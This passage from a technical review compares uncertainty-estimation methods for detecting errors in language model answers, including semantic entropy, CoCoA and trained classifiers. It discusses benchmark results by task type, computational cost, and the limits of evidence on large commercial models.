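| Question answering | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.780 |
| Answers from retrieved texts | 0.689 | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.745 |
| Summaries | 0.579 | 0.531 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| Mathematics | 0.714 | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.781 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Code | 0.609 | 0.615 | 0.584 | 0.666 |
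| Tool calls | 0.769 | – | 0.640 | 0.892 |

These figures may overstate how well the weaker methods perform. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.5, although many are within 0.01 of it. Some should fall below 0.5 by chance, so the evaluation may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way. A user without labels wouldn't know which scores to reverse. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy also have identical AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on four of the eight task groups, although perplexity uses one answer and length-normalised entropy uses five.

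Uncertainty estimation works best on **short factual answers**. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, all six families of estimators did better than chance on them, and the best families used token probabilities, alone or with sampling. Even here, the best estimator for one model can be mediocre for another.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for long answers because one false statement can make a mostly accurate response count as wrong. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, the number of tokens in the response had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty estimator. The share of responses with an unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A constant risk of error per sentence could produce this pattern. At a 10% risk, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would contain at least one error. Length would then predict which responses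 contain an error, but not which sentences to doubt. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the token count performed close to chance.

On **reasoning** tasks, methods that compare samples did better in the tests by Ou and colleagues, but in OpenHalDet, semantic entropy was barely better than chance on mathematics for the two Llama models. This may be because the method grouped full solutions, in which case different routes to the same number can look like different answers. Extracting the final number first would avoid this and make an entailment model unnecessary.

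**Code** gives weak results in both benchmarks. Neither text similarity nor token probability measures what code does when it runs. Two programs can look very different and do the same thing, and changing one character can make a program fail. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so individual AUROCs had margins of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. On HumanEval, P(True) was the best estimator for Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUROC of 0.703, but its AUROC for Llama-3.2-1B was only 0.357.

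Perplexity works better for tool calls, in which a model writes a structured command for another program, than for ordinary questions. A correct command can usually be worded in only a few ways, which may be why its token probabilities are more informative.

### Combining token probabilities and similarity

Token probabilities and differences between samples can identify different errors, so several methods combine them. Vashurin and colleagues introduced CoCoA in 2025. It multiplies the uncertainty of a target answer $y^*$ by its average dissimilarity to $N$ sampled answers:

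$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}}(y^* \mid x) = u(y^* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y^*, y^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $u$ is the target answer's NLL, with or without length normalisation, and $s$ is a similarity such as the cosine between embeddings. The average dissimilarity estimates how far the target is from a randomly chosen answer. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Probability of the target answer | NLL | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
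|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.241 |

In each of the top two rows, the samples are so similar that semantic entropy would probably put them in one group and give the question a score of zero. CoCoA still separates the two questions by token probability. But if every sample has the same embedding as the target, the dissimilarity is zero and so is CoCoA's score, whatever the token probabilities are. A confident error also remains hard to detect, because both factors are small.

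In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied how often each signal fails. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including financial questions, summaries of invented financial texts and photographs of handwritten cheques. There were both right and wrong answers for 26 combinations of model and dataset. By default, they drew ten answers per question and grouped those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above a chosen threshold.

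Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group. The share of wrong answers for which this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. Token-based uncertainty still tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. However, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer.

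Not all of the single groups are repeated errors. The encoder may have placed answers with different names or amounts close enough together to be merged. Von Neumann entropy uses the same cosine similarities without a grouping threshold. For GPT-5.4, its AUROC was 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, compared with 0.492 and 0.500 for semantic entropy. The samples therefore contained information about errors that the grouping discarded.

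Pawar and colleagues tested three combinations of their own besides CoCoA:

- **TopK** adds the average token entropy of the sampled answers to the variance of their average log-probabilities. The entropy uses only the few most likely tokens that the service returns at each step.
- **Gated** uses an entropy over meanings if the answers form several groups. If they form only one, it uses a classifier that learned from labelled answers to predict errors from token probabilities.
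- **Stacked** gives the token features, the meaning-based features and the number of groups to a single trained classifier for every question.

The next table shows the average AUROC over the seven datasets for GPT-5.4, using the best version of each method, and how many of the 26 comparisons each family led.

| Method | Labelled training data | Average AUROC, GPT-5.4 | Comparisons led or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
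| Meaning-based scores | no | 0.647 | 1 |
| TopK | no | 0.695 | 5 |
| CoCoA | no | 0.677 | 7 |
| Gated | yes | 0.608 | 3 |
| Stacked | yes | 0.684 | 11 |

On GPT-5.4, CoCoA improved on ordinary semantic entropy (0.550) by 0.127, but on Von Neumann entropy by only 0.030. The study did not test the NLL or perplexity of the target answer alone, so its results don't show how much comparing the answer with samples adds to token probability. Agnimo and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They found that CoCoA and plain sequence probability ranked responses similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78.

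Stacked was the most consistent method across all four models. Its best version was within 0.05 of the leading AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons. Picking the best of its three versions after the test gives it some advantage over TopK, which has only one. Stacked was also trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, and Pawar and colleagues did not test whether it transfers to new tasks.

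Gated combines two scores that are on different scales. With ten answers, a nine-to-one split has an ordinary entropy of 0.33, but the classifier can give a question a score of 0.5 when all its answers agree. Gated would then rank the unanimous answers as more uncertain than the divided ones, even if the classifier puts the chance of an error at no more than 50%. This may help explain why Gated did worse than chance for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries (0.409) and on long questions about regulatory filings (0.435).

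Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped a competitor's. Sampling temperature could matter more than the choice of method. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of the Stacked versions fell from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the average rose from 0.634 to 0.706.

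### Cost and access

The table assumes ten samples for sampling methods and five members for ensembles. Every method needs some labelled examples to set a threshold for accepting answers, even those that need no training.

| Family | Language model responses | Extra models | Training | Is text alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | 1 | none | none | no, needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens |
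| Mean token entropy | 1 | none | none | no, needs the distribution at every step |
| P(True) | 1 and a short self-check, plus samples in some versions | none | none | no, needs the probability of "true" |
| Classifier on hidden states | 1 | small classifier | labelled answers or sampled entropies | no, needs hidden states |
| Semantic entropy by counting | 10 | entailment model | none | yes |
| SEU, degree and eigenvalue scores | 10 | sentence encoder or entailment model | none | yes |
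| Semantic density | 11 | entailment model | none | no, needs sequence probabilities |
| CoCoA | 11 | sentence encoder | none | no, needs sequence probabilities |
| Comparison between models | 10 in total | other language models and an encoder | none | yes |
| LoRA ensemble | 5 | none | five adapters | no, needs the weights |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | none | five full models | no, needs the weights |

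The extra computation for ten samples depends on the lengths of the question and the answer. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and an answer has 20, so the model processes 220 tokens for one answer. If the system processes the question once and reuses the result, ten more samples bring the total to 200 + 11 × 20 = 420 tokens, or 1.9 times as many. If every sample is a separate request that processes the question again, the total is 11 × 220 = 2,420 tokens, or 11 times as many.

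Reusing the question saves little when the model reasons at length. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, one requires 2,200 tokens including the question, and eleven require 22,200, about ten times as many. For short answers, time increases by a larger factor than the token count, because a model reads the question in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

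The encoder or entailment model adds less computation than the language model because it is usually far smaller. Grouping ten answers requires at most 45 comparisons, which take only 90 runs of the entailment model because each pair is checked in both directions.

Sampling is easier to justify when the samples also improve the answer. A system that already takes a majority vote over ten solutions can compute a similarity score from them with almost no extra computation. For a system that would otherwise give one answer, sequence probability is the natural first test, if the service returns it. In OpenHalDet, single-response methods sometimes performed almost as well as sampling methods with much less computation, although sampling was more competitive on reasoning and code.

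### Large commercial models

There is little evidence on large models. RAGTruth has human-labelled responses from only six models, and Agnimo and colleagues used the three small ones with open weights, all from 2023. OpenHalDet fully tests models of up to 14 billion parameters and adds selected results for one with 70 billion. None of these studies includes the largest models in use in October 2026.

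Ou and colleagues tested seven text-only estimators on DeepSeek-V3 but left this model out of their overall ranking. On TriviaQA, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.699 to 0.836 for the four small models. On GSM8K without reasoning, its AUROC was 0.685, well below BSDetector's 0.810. On HumanEval, six of the seven estimators scored below 0.5. The abstract's claim that the degree and eigenvalue scores consistently do best therefore doesn't hold for the largest model tested.

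A capable model may give the same answer in almost every sample, which leaves little disagreement to measure. This partly fits the results for GPT-5.4, where semantic entropy scored within 0.02 of chance on four of seven datasets. But Von Neumann entropy did much better with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4.1-mini on the financial summaries (0.750 against 0.468) and the cheques (0.774 against 0.581). Pawar and colleagues caution that these differences do not show an effect of model capability.

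Access to token probabilities also varies between models from one provider. Pawar and colleagues asked OpenAI's service for five candidate tokens at each step, but it returned only one for GPT-5.4. One candidate is enough to compute sequence probability, perplexity and CoCoA, but not token entropy. The entropy term in TopK is then zero, so TopK's AUROCs for GPT-5.4 come entirely from the variance between answers. More candidates can help when the answer depends on a single date or amount. On a set of finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721. A system that depends on token entropy may therefore get worse, or stop working, when its developer switches to a newer model.

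None of the four studies tested a deep ensemble or a LoRA ensemble. The survey by Ou and colleagues lists 11 ensemble methods, but their experiments include only methods that work with a single trained model. Their rankings can't show whether disagreement between separately trained models would detect errors better than sequence probability or the similarity of sampled answers.
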